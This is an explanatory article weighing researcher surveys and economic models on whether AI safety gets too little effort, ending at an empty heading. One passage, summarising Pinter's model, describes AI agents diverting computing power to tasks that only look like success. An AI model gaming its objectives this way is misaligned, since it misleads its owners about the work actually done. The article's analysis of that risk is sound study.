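# Researcher surveys and insider testimony on whether AI safety is underprioritized

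## What it would mean for AI safety to be underprioritized

AI safety is the effort to reduce the risks that artificial intelligence systems pose, from everyday chatbot errors to catastrophes such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of human control over advanced systems. People have long disputed whether it gets enough attention, drawing on surveys of AI researchers and on insider testimony, meaning statements by current or former staff about their company's safety practices. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that 70% of respondents in 2023 thought society should give safety research higher priority. People from frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose models (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta), have resigned publicly, signed open letters and spoken to reporters to say that companies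 put speed ahead of safety.

Safety effort can take the form of money, staff time, computing power or a delay in training or releasing a system. In the economist's sense, AI safety is underprioritized if it receives less effort than the social optimum, the level at which the harm prevented by one more unit of effort equals what society gives up to provide it. In ordinary speech, "underprioritized" means only that safety gets less than the speaker thinks it should. People easily confuse the two meanings, and the everyday one is much easier to establish.

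### Spending, neglect and pace

People debating whether AI safety is underprioritized tend to conflate three claims. The spending claim is that society devotes too little to safety research. The neglect claim is that a particular company skips, rushes or under-resources its own safety procedures. The pace claim is that AI development moves too fast for safety work to keep up, however careful that work is.

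The spending claim is about the total spent by companies, governments, universities and charities, so it can be true even if no company has misbehaved. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, defend a version that covers nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis, without any appeal to the far future, implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

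The neglect claim is narrower and easier to test, because procedures leave records, such as the dates of safety tests and product launches. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites press reports of leading companies rushing their dangerous-capability evaluations (tests of whether a model could help cause serious harm) or running them only after release. Neglect is harder to catch before release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there is no established way to validate, at that stage, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. A company can also fully comply with weak procedures, so finding no neglect would not refute the spending claim.

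*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a formal model of the pace claim. Two firms each choose how fast to advance, from a standstill to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate below full speed. The risk of disaster is zero as long as the leading firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it moves above, both firms face a risk that can grow with the distance. The model does not include spending on safety, and the threshold can catch up only if firms slow down.

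Speed alone does not prove the pace claim, though. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the interval between consequential capability changes with the time people need to assess and respond to each one. Even when changes come faster than responses, existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or a developer may delay deployment until further controls are ready.

Researchers distinguish between wanting more safety research and wanting slower AI progress. Grace and colleagues also asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 39% chose faster, and the rest preferred the current speed. Even if everyone who chose slower progress also wanted more safety research, they would account for only half of the 70% who wanted more.

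The more money can speed up safety work, the more the spending claim and the pace claim overlap. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing through the period in which AI takes over AI research. The labs put 5% of their computing power into safety. Gan assumes diminishing returns, so raising the share to 25% makes safety learning only about 1.6 times as fast. In the baseline scenario, this increase cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, while a rule shared by all three labs on how much computing power goes into capability research cuts it to 4.1%. The 75% is a judgment from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the difference between the two results matters more than the exact probabilities. That difference would be smaller if safety work had steeper returns.

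### The social optimum and the company's share of the harm

Safety spending prevents less harm per dollar as it grows, because early tests catch the obvious failures and later ones look for rarer faults. The social optimum is the point beyond which another million dollars would prevent less than a million dollars' worth of harm. Some risk remains at that point because removing it would cost more than the harm it would prevent.

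A company making the same comparison weighs the whole cost of its safety work against only the part of the harm that would fall on the company itself. That part is limited because a firm cannot pay out more than it has, and because in the very worst cases nobody would be left to sue. Trout considered a damages award of $20 billion, roughly the limit of what commercial insurers would cover, and judged from mid-2025 finances that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could absorb it while many of the startups might not. But Trout concluded that other distortions matter at least as much as bankruptcy, such as the race for market share and the tendency of safety research to benefit rivals who paid nothing for it.

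Economists have modeled underprioritization in several largely equivalent ways. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models each company that deploys AI agents as counting only a fraction of the social cost of unchecked output. A planner acting for society would count the full cost, so a company that counts less does too little checking. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a model of cyber risk, the planner solves the same problem as the firm but with the loss scaled up.

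The share of harm that a company bears also differs by type of harm. Trout expects competition to induce considerable safety work on faults that annoy customers, such as a chatbot inventing company policies. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models ordinary errors and finds that competing firms that build products on a supplier's AI model generally invest more in safety than would maximize their industry's profit, while the supplier may invest too little. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, for which a company's share of the harm is probably smallest.

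### A worked model

Suppose a harm costing society L dollars will occur with probability p0 if nobody spends money on safety, and that spending s lowers the probability to p0·e^(−ks). The constant k measures how effective the spending is. With k = 0.5 per billion dollars, each extra billion removes about 39% of the remaining risk.

Society's expected cost is the spending plus the expected harm:

s + p0·L·e^(−ks)

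One more dollar is worth spending as long as it prevents at least a dollar of expected harm. The amount it prevents is k·p0·L·e^(−ks), which shrinks as s grows. Setting this equal to 1 and solving for s gives the social optimum:

s (society) = ln(k·p0·L)/k

A company that bears a fraction θ of the harm does the same sum with θL in place of L:

s (company) = ln(k·p0·θ·L)/k

Subtracting one from the other, p0 and L cancel:

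gap = ln(1/θ)/k

If the company bears a tenth of the harm (θ = 0.1) and k = 0.5 per billion dollars, the gap is 2.30/0.5, or about 4.6 billion dollars.

Suppose the harm is $1 trillion and the starting probability is 10%. Society's best spending is then about $7.8 billion, which lowers the probability to 0.2%. The company stops at about $3.2 billion, which leaves the probability at 2%. The remaining risk is ten times the optimal level because, in this model, that ratio always equals 1/θ, whatever the value of k. A shortfall that is small in dollars because safety spending works well can therefore leave just as large a multiple of the optimal risk.

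As long as both spending levels are positive, the gap depends on neither the size of the harm nor its starting probability. Two people could disagree tenfold about the odds of catastrophe and still agree on the gap. If the starting probability is only 1%, however, the company spends nothing and society's optimum falls to $3.2 billion, which is then the whole gap. At 0.1%, society should spend nothing either, so the gap vanishes even though the company still bears only a tenth of the harm. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses nearly the same exponential curve but adds a portion of risk that no spending can remove. It also finds that optimal spending is zero in scenarios that combine a low risk of extinction with ineffective means of reducing it.

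The gap is very sensitive to the two numbers it does depend on. In billions of dollars, with k per billion:

| | k = 0.1 | k = 0.5 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.5 | 6.9 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| θ = 0.1 | 23 | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| θ = 0.01 | 46 | 9.2 | 2.3 |

(The 46 requires an expected harm, p0·L, of more than $1 trillion. Below that the company would spend nothing and the formula would no longer apply.)

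Nobody has good values for either number. Jones expresses effectiveness as the share of removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate, and varies it in the simulations from 0 to 99%, nearly its full possible range.

The model also has no rival labs. In Gan's model, each lab counts only its own share of the hazard that its speed adds, which corresponds to θ, but it also gains by arriving first. Gan estimates that this gain accounts for 65% of the difference in catastrophe probability between racing and a common rule in the baseline, and 44% when the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%. Both figures are averages over the two orders in which the gain from arriving first and the uncounted hazard can be removed. The percentages do not carry over directly, because Gan's labs choose a speed and not a safety budget, but they suggest that a gap computed from θ alone could be much too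 small. Even Gan's common rule falls short of the social optimum, because it serves the labs' joint interest and ignores losses to everyone else.

Pinter (2026), however, cautions in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* that spending more on verification does not necessarily leave people better off. In Pinter's model, AI agents divert computing power from useful work to tasks that only look like success, and owners can pay for verification to discourage this. When all firms verify more, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and part of the intended benefit is lost. A small coordinated shift of money from AI capacity to verification can still make people better off. Whether verification spending should rise or fall may therefore depend on where the money comes from.

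### The sign of a gap and its size

A researcher who answers that safety research deserves "more" priority thinks actual effort is below the right level. The answer doesn't include values for k or θ, so it doesn't show how large the gap is. It is compatible with every entry in the table, from $350 million to $46 billion. "Much more" ranks above "more", but it doesn't specify an amount either.

The percentage of respondents who answer "more" does not measure the size of the shortfall. If the true shortfall were one million dollars and everybody knew it, 100% would answer "more". Readers can easily mistake this agreement about direction for evidence of magnitude. Trout comes close to this in reading the survey result as "suggesting systemic underinvestment". It may be fair to infer underinvestment, but "systemic" suggests a scale that nobody asked the respondents about.

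A respondent needs a rough idea of how much effort society puts into AI safety now, and needs to weigh what extra effort would displace, even to judge whether society should do more or less. Otherwise, an answer of "more" is closer to a wish than to a judgment about the social optimum.

A measured gap is an estimate, in dollars, staff or computing power, of how far actual safety effort is from the social optimum. Estimating it requires information that survey questions about priorities don't collect. Jones's estimate that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is optimal in most scenarios, for example, rests on assumed values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the worth of a life. Insiders could supply some of the missing information. An employee may know how much computing power a safety team received, which would establish the actual effort at one company. The optimum is harder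 to estimate because it depends on harms to outsiders and on how well untried research would work, and working at the company gives no special insight into either.

### Four kinds of evidence, four questions

Most of the evidence on whether AI safety is underprioritized comes from surveys, resignations, open letters and anonymous accounts. A survey puts the same question to a defined group, including people who would never have volunteered a view. A resignation ties a complaint to a named person, who usually gives something up by leaving. An open letter shows that many people agree, but it can include only claims that every signer accepts. An anonymous account, usually given to a reporter, can let people who fear reprisal speak, but readers can't judge the speaker's position or motives.

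1. Who spoke, and who did not? For a survey this starts with the response rate, the share of people invited who answered. The worry is non-response bias, the error that arises when those who answer hold different views from those who do not. The counterpart for insider testimony is the selection of speakers: who resigns, who signs and who stays silent. Ten critics from a staff of twelve are a different matter from ten out of a thousand.

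2. What exactly did they assert? A statement may support the spending claim, the neglect claim or the pace claim, and support for one often gets quoted as support for another. Wording matters as well, because a framing effect, a change in answers that comes from the form of a question and not its substance, can shift a result.

3. What did the speaker stand to gain or lose? Giving up pay in order to speak lends a complaint some weight. Safety researchers, on the other hand, benefit when safety budgets grow. Trout proposes mandatory insurance for AI companies and works for an AI insurer, though the insurer did not fund the research. None of this makes a speaker wrong. The useful comparison is a likelihood ratio: how much more probable is the statement if the claim is true than if it is false? A statement that the speaker would have made either way has a ratio of one and should move nobody.

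4. What can anyone check? Dates, budgets, internal documents and published commitments can confirm or contradict a statement. If a former employee alleges that a company released a model before finishing a test, records could settle the matter. The complaint that the leadership does not take safety seriously is much harder to settle, even when the person making it sat in the room.

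## The AI Impacts surveys of machine-learning researchers

AI Impacts, a research organization in Berkeley, California, ran the survey behind the 70% figure. Katja Grace, who leads its research, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, but has published results only for the first three rounds. Around October 2025, when the paper on the 2023 survey appeared in a journal, Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the 2024 results were "coming soon", but they don't seem to have been published since. The latest available answers are from October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT.

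### How the 2023 survey worked

Grace's team wrote to people who had published in 2022 in any of six leading venues for AI research: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team found email addresses for 20,066 authors, or 92% of its list, but 1,607 of them did not work. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

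The 2022 round surveyed only researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 738 of them (17%) responded. The wider pool in 2023 probably doesn't explain changes between the two rounds, because Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML had much the same opinions as the full sample.

To test whether payment would raise the response rate, the team first offered $50 to 1,003 randomly chosen authors and nothing to another 1,003. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. It also sent an announcement in advance and at least four reminders. The survey took a median of about 16 minutes.

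The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, because the team did not want people's opinions about risk to affect whether they took part. Recipients could still have guessed that the survey covered risk, since the emails linked to earlier rounds and named some of the organizers and their affiliations.

Each participant got a random selection of the questions, which kept the survey short. About half of the respondents, 1,329 people, answered the question about the priority of safety research, and most of the others never saw it. Those who answered are therefore close to a random sample of the respondents.

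### The priority question

Grace and colleagues defined AI safety research as AI-related research that aims mainly to minimize the potential risks of AI systems rather than improve their capabilities. Risk reduction that is a by-product of better capabilities doesn't count. Respondents saw four examples: making machine-learning algorithms easier for people to interpret, studying long-term existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or its long-run prospects), formally verifying AI systems, and policy research on how to maximize the public benefits of AI. Half of the 2023 respondents saw a fifth example, measuring and reducing bias in AI models. The question was "How much should society prioritize AI safety research", relative to how much it does now.

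AI Impacts reports that in 2023, 34% of respondents answered "much more", 36% "more", 22% "about the same", 6% "less" and 2% "much less". Those who wanted more priority outnumbered those who wanted less by almost nine to one. Pillay (2024) still overstated the result in TIME by writing that researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritize safety research, since 30% did not ask for any increase.

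Support was much lower in 2016:

| Round | Answers | "More" or "much more" | Sampling error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 167 | 49% | ±7.6 points |
| 2022 | 263 | 68% | ±5.6 points |
| 2023 | 1,329 | 70% | ±2.5 points |

(AI Impacts first reported the 2022 figure as 69%; the journal paper gives 68%.)

The jump between 2016 and 2022 is too big to be sampling error, but the two-point rise after that could easily be. The trend is hard to interpret because respondents compared the level they preferred with the level they thought society had reached at the time. If safety research grew between 2016 and 2023, and respondents noticed, the level they wanted must have grown even faster.

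The answers bear on only part of the spending claim, because research is one component of safety effort. A person could answer "more" without a view on whether companies should delay launches or give more computing power to testing, and respondents didn't have to judge whether a particular company neglects its own procedures. The definition of safety research is also broad, so a researcher who regards talk of extinction as a distraction could still answer "more" because they want more work on interpretability or public benefits.

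Respondents also did not have to say how society should pay for more safety research. It could cut research on AI capabilities, cut cancer research or raise taxes, and respondents were not asked which of these they would accept or how much. Many people would probably want more of almost any worthwhile activity if asked about it this way. In this case, some of the money would presumably go to the respondents' own field.

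### Answers that complicate the 70%

The same survey included a question that did involve a comparison. Respondents read an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, about what is now usually called the alignment problem. Russell wrote that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want," because a system that pursues an objective will often push anything the objective leaves out to an extreme value. If people care about one of those things, the outcome may be terrible even though the system did its job.

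According to AI Impacts, 41% of respondents called this a very important problem, and another 13% put it among the most important in the field. Most (57%) thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But when asked how valuable it is to work on it today compared with other AI problems, 31% said more valuable, 39% equally valuable and 30% less valuable.

The last result is hard to reconcile with reading the 70% as support for shifting researchers toward safety. If an extra researcher would do as much good on another AI problem as on alignment, moving one over gains nothing. On that reading, 69% of respondents saw no case for a shift toward Russell's problem at the time. But Russell's problem is only one topic within safety research, and some respondents may have thought it important but too early to work on. Some may also have wanted new money from outside AI, which would take nothing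 from the other problems. Even so, a lead of nearly nine to one shrank to a tie when the question compared one specific problem with alternatives.

Grace and colleagues also asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future risks from AI came from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". A respondent could believe this and still want more safety research, for instance because they worry about different things. More respondents (86%) considered the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, worthy of substantial or extreme concern than any other scenario.

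Support for prioritizing safety research also doesn't simply follow estimates of catastrophe. The median probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in all three rounds, while support for more safety research rose by about 20 points. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability fell from 14% to 9%, but support did not fall. Arguments for or against the extinction estimates therefore don't automatically apply to the 70% support figure.

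About 35% of respondents preferred slower AI progress and 38% preferred faster, a statistical tie given that only 675 people answered the question. More chose "much faster" (16%) than "much slower" (5%). Respondents were told to assume that any change in pace would affect all projects equally, so they didn't have to worry that slowing down would let a rival take the lead.

These answers may be out of date. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey of AI researchers in which more than half favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Opinion has probably shifted, but the wording of the questions also explains some of the difference. Grace and colleagues asked about AI progress in general, and a researcher might want to hold back the most capable models while welcoming faster progress on everything else.

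### What the other 85% might think

The sampling error of 2.5 points accounts only for chance variation in a random sample. The respondents chose to take part, and 85% of the invited researchers did not answer, so sampling error is probably not the main uncertainty.

Let x be the share of non-respondents who would have answered "more" or "much more". Support among everyone invited is then

0.15 × 70% + 0.85 × x = 10.5% + 0.85x

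Based on the data alone, support could be anywhere from 10.5%, if no non-respondent would have agreed, to 95.5%, if all of them would have. That range is 85 points wide, compared with five points when only sampling error is counted.

The extremes are not credible. Setting the expression equal to 50% gives x = 46.5%, so the majority would disappear only if support among non-respondents were at least 23.5 points lower than among respondents.

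At that break-even point, people who did not want safety research prioritized more would make up 30% of respondents and 53.5% of non-respondents, making them 56% as common in the first group as in the second. Grace and colleagues measured similar ratios for several demographic groups by looking up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Researchers working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Imbalances nearly as large as the one needed therefore did occur in this survey, but by employer and gender. A similar imbalance by opinion would require views on safety research to strongly influence whether people answered an email that hardly hinted at the subject.

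The demographic imbalances alone can't bias the result much. Suppose that industry researchers make up 30% of non-respondents, and so about 18% of respondents, and that support among them is 40 points lower than among academics. Support among non-respondents would be only about 5 points lower than among respondents, far less than 23.5 points.

Some people decline the survey because of their opinions. In the 2024 round, the team gave people who declined a link where they could explain why. Only twelve used it, and two of them said one of their reasons was to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as advocacy for slowing AI progress. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace says this tiny poll suggests something like 10% of non-respondents could have such reasons, though she doubts the share is that high. Support for more safety research among everyone invited would be 64% if 10% of non-respondents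 had such reasons, none of that 10% wanted more safety research, and the other non-respondents held the same views as the respondents.

Self-selection can have much larger effects when people know what they are signing up for. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same extinction question to people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard. Their median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% among the surveyed researchers. Part of this difference probably reflects the different population, small changes in wording and format, and two years of AI progress. The comparison shows why it was worth keeping the researchers' invitation vague, but it doesn't show how much bias remained in their answers.

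Grace defends the 15% response rate as normal or even high for such a survey. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, with about 10% expected for invitation lists of more than 20,000 people, and a 2025 University College London survey that got 4%. Critics in online discussions have compared the 15% with the 60% or more that leading medical journals ask for. Neither comparison is strong evidence about whether the results are biased. A low response rate biases the results only if the decision to respond is correlated with the opinions being measured, which can happen even when the rate is typical.

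### The critics and Grace's replies

Most published criticism concerns extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that many questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required respondents to assume that machines would eventually be able to outperform people at every task. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the survey raised the prospect of human extinction without specifying how it would happen.

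The priority question contains neither the assumption that troubled Dietterich nor the unexplained extinction that van Erven raised. Extinction may still have affected the answers indirectly, because it comes up on the third page of the survey and many respondents had probably read about it before they reached the priority question. Dietterich's refusal matters more. He is a senior researcher who stayed out because of his opinion of the survey's perspective, and refusals like his could make the 70% too high.

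Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, also received an invitation and ignored it, as she usually does when strangers ask her for work. She suspected that people who answer such surveys get less email or are more eager to be heard, and so tend to be more junior. Grace and colleagues found that authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as authors in general. They also found that seniority made little difference to answers about extremely bad outcomes, but they do not report the same comparison for the priority question.

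Mitchell also criticized the choice of venues, which left out the main AI ethics conferences. This omission might well have lowered the result on the priority question, since people who study fairness and accountability have reason to want more research on bias and public benefit, both of which were among the examples.

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2023 survey. Scientific American reports that some researchers suspected backers of effective altruism had influenced the framing of the extinction questions. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use resources for the greatest possible benefit and increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people thought. In a later AI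 Impacts FAQ, she adds that funding for such work was easy to find and that much of it went to respondents to reduce bias. It is hard to see how funders could have swayed the answers to a question that has barely changed since 2016. They could more easily have influenced which questions were asked, and an organization worried about AI risk may not think to ask what society should give up to reduce it.

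The FAQ gives several replies about non-response, and some support the 70% figure better than others. Grace points out that 95% of the people who answered anything in 2023 reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. This applies equally to the priority question. Even if everyone who quit or skipped it would have opposed more priority, support among people who answered at least one question would be about 64%. Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering. Counting them all as opponents would lower support from 70% to 59% of those who opened it. Neither calculation covers the far larger number who never opened the survey.

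Grace also argues that professional AI safety researchers are too few to skew the results much, even if they are more likely to respond. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of machines smarter than humans, an answer that nearly all safety researchers would presumably give. The argument also works well for the question about safety research. Even if all of that 10.3% wanted more of it, so did about 67% of the other respondents.

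In the online discussion *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), Markus Anderljung suggested looking up the characteristics of non-respondents and checking whether those characteristics were associated with particular answers. The 2023 team did both, but it checked answers about when human-level AI would arrive and how good or bad its effects would be. The information about who responded is useful for any question, but no one has reported whether industry researchers or highly cited authors want less safety research than others.

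Among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. This is Grace's strongest reply to the charge of alarmism. People who have hardly considered a subject are unlikely to take a survey because of it, so enthusiasts cannot have produced the median. The result is good evidence about the extinction estimate, but it doesn't show whether these respondents want more safety research, since someone who has never thought about superhuman machines may have firm views on deepfakes or biased hiring software. The anonymized answers are public, so anyone could make the same comparison for the question about prioritizing safety research.

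### Percentages against odds

Even with a perfect sample, answers can depend heavily on how a question is asked. Grace and colleagues recount that when the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates to estimate existential risks from AI in different ways, the estimates differed by a factor of almost a million. The group with the much lower estimates had first seen examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X".

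That version changed both the examples and the answer format, so the effect can't be attributed to the use of odds alone. The examples might remind people how small a probability can be, but they might also pull answers down toward the numbers mentioned.

In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace gives several reasons for doubting that her respondents made a comparable mistake. A person who believes the chance is 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave probabilities well above 5%, and it would be odd if those were also failed attempts at tiny numbers. As far as she knows, the effect has turned up only once, among people with less quantitative training. She also notes that respondents who had thought more about the subject gave somewhat higher estimates, although they had presumably come across other unlikely events. The rounding argument is persuasive for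 respondents who already have a tiny probability in mind, but less so for those who have no number in mind until asked and pick 5% because it sounds small.

AI researchers' forecasts depend on how questions are framed. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the combined forecast put a 50% chance at 2047. When they asked the same about every occupation, the date was 2116. A 69-year gap is large for two events that ought to happen at around the same time, though the questions also had different lead-ins. Answers to the first question also depended on its format. Respondents asked to name a year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked to name a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

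The priority question does not ask for a number, so respondents could not be off by a factor of a million. Grace and colleagues tested one change in its wording. Adding the example about bias shifted the average answer by 0.03 standard deviations, which is well within chance. This suggests that the choice of examples matters little, but the test was mild because neither version mentioned that more safety research could mean less of something else. A harder test would tell half the respondents that the money must come from other AI research, then ask whether they still wanted more safety research. None of the three published rounds included this test, and AI researchers have no particular training in weighing such tradeoffs for society.

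## Surveys that gave a different picture

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a University College London (UCL) survey of 4,260 researchers and reported that "only 3% of AI researchers prioritise existential risks". Karanam, a member of the team, went further in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answering the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". The 3% figure seems at first to contradict the AI Impacts result, but it measures something much narrower than whether researchers are concerned.

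### What the 3% counts

The UCL team drew its sample from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. It found 165,226 people who had posted work in four AI-related categories between January 2020 and February 2024, picked 99,516 of them at random and emailed them in June 2024. It sent two reminders and offered no payment. This population is broader than the one AI Impacts surveyed because it includes scientists who apply AI tools in other fields and social scientists who study AI.

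The response rate depends on who counts as a respondent. O'Donovan's team at UCL gives 7.6%, based on the 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 finished it (5.3% of those invited), and the team analyzed 4,260 responses (4.3%). In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace compares "4%" with her own survey's 15%. She also complains that the team didn't make clear how it chose its population, excluded a fifth of the completed surveys and reported no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias.

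The comparison of response rates slightly favors AI Impacts, because its 15% includes anyone who answered a single question. Counting only people who reached the end, the rates are about 14% for AI Impacts and 5.3% for UCL. The 2026 UCL paper also partly answers the complaint about opacity by describing the list and explaining that the team kept only completed surveys from people who had ticked a consent box. But it doesn't compare respondents with non-respondents, so it is unknown how the 4,260 differ from the other 95,000.

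The 3% comes from one open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" 3,718 people answered it. One researcher read a tenth of the answers and drafted a list of topics. The team refined the list, then sorted all the answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three per answer. They put 3.4% of the answers, from about 126 people, under existential risk.

A figure this small depends a good deal on how the team divided its categories. It counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. One respondent whose answer the team filed under "safety" warned that AGI was approaching and "we are not ready". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most tasks.) Many readers would take the warning as a fear of catastrophe. AI Impacts, by contrast, had asked about extinction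 and severe disempowerment together.

The five categories add up to 12%, which is an upper limit because one answer could fall into several categories and some answers about advanced AI may not express fear. The share whose greatest worry was that advanced AI would escape control or destroy humanity is therefore between 3.4% and 12%. Karanam acknowledges that more people worried about control or alignment than about existential risk, though the title does not reflect this.

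The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Nearly a quarter of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, which all concern how people use AI after it leaves the laboratory. The 3% figure for existential risk doesn't show that researchers are unworried about it, just as the 8.8% figure for misinformation doesn't show that they are unworried about that.

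### Naming a worry and rating one

They do worry about misinformation, as another question in the same survey makes clear. The UCL team also gave respondents a list of possible harms and let them tick as many as they liked. Tech Brew (2025) reported the most popular choices, which can be set beside the closest categories from the open question:

| Worry | Ticked on a list | Named unprompted as the greatest worry |
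|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77% | 8.8% |
| Use of personal data without consent | 65% | 4.0% (privacy) |
| Cybercrime | 59% | 2.1% (fraud and security) |

The categories don't match exactly, and some people who feared cybercrime were probably counted under "malicious use". Even so, the same researchers in the same month were about nine times as likely to tick misinformation on a list as to name it themselves.

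An unprompted question understates how many people hold a concern, and a prompted one can overstate it. A person with six serious worries can name only one when asked for "one thing", so an open question mostly shows what is uppermost in people's minds. Ticking a box takes little effort and doesn't stop anyone from ticking others, and the list may remind people of harms they would never have thought of on their own. Dietterich raised an objection to prompting in Scientific American when he argued that asking researchers about extinction inherently promotes the idea.

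The ratio between the two kinds of number varies too much across the table to convert one into the other reliably. Multiplying 3.4% by the ratio for misinformation gives 30%, but using the ratio for cybercrime gives 95%.

The UCL answers are also consistent with the 5% median probability of an extremely bad outcome in the AI Impacts surveys. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and considers a flood of fake news almost certain could sensibly name fake news. Misinformation also topped the list of concerns that AI Impacts offered its respondents. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), which compared AI practitioners with the public, again found inaccurate information among the most pressing concerns.

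The answers also date from the summer of 2024, when 51% of the UCL respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable. Of those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. If AI progress since then has persuaded more researchers that AGI is inevitable, the 3% figure is probably too low today.

### Whether the surveys conflict

O'Donovan's team did not ask whether society should prioritize safety research more, so any conflict with the 70% has to be inferred. Grace and colleagues defined safety research broadly, so a researcher most worried about biased algorithms (4.5% in the UCL survey) or systems that nobody can explain (3.8%) could easily have answered "more". But the UCL result is evidence against reading the 70% as a call for more work on extinction specifically.

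In another UCL result, 87% of respondents said that AI's benefits were greater than its risks or that the two were about equal, and only 9% said that the risks were greater. This seems to count more against the view that AI safety is underprioritized, but it compares total benefits with total risks, whereas the best amount of safety work for society depends on what one more unit of effort would achieve. Most people think cars do more good than harm, and many of them would still pay for better brakes. O'Donovan's team cites a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues in which the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits.

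The UCL paper also cites a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Some 77% gave priority to designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% to pursuing AGI directly. The wording favored the first option, since hardly anyone would endorse an unacceptable balance. Still, respondents had to choose between a cautious goal and an ambitious one, which the priority question did not require.

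Two thirds of the researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed wanted the makers of AI systems to be responsible for what those systems do. In the worked model at the start, that would increase θ, the fraction of the harm that a company bears. Companies would then have reason to spend more on safety even if research budgets didn't grow.

O'Donovan's team concludes that policymakers and researchers should work on risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. The 3% is weak support for this, because the share of people who name a harm as their greatest worry is a poor guide to how much society should spend on preventing it. An unlikely harm can deserve a large budget if it would be bad enough. Karanam says the answers were valuable for what they showed about perceptions of risk, not for their predictive power. On that view, they can't establish which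 risks deserve funding.

Industry researchers were less likely to respond to the AI Impacts surveys, which could have skewed the results. Karanam reports that the 3% figure was much the same in universities and in industry. If opinions on safety research are also similar in both, the low industry response did little to distort the 70% figure.

### An earlier majority

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers in 2019 for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, and 68% said that AI safety should be prioritized more than it was. The sampling error is about four points either way. AI Impacts found 49% in 2016 and initially reported 69% for 2022, so nearly all of the increase may have happened by 2019, three years before ChatGPT.

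Zhang's team used its own broad definition of safety, which makes it hard to draw a firm conclusion. A broader definition gives more people a reason to say safety should be a higher priority. The result is more useful as a replication, because a different team using different wording also found that about two thirds of researchers wanted safety prioritized more.

### How well researchers know the arguments

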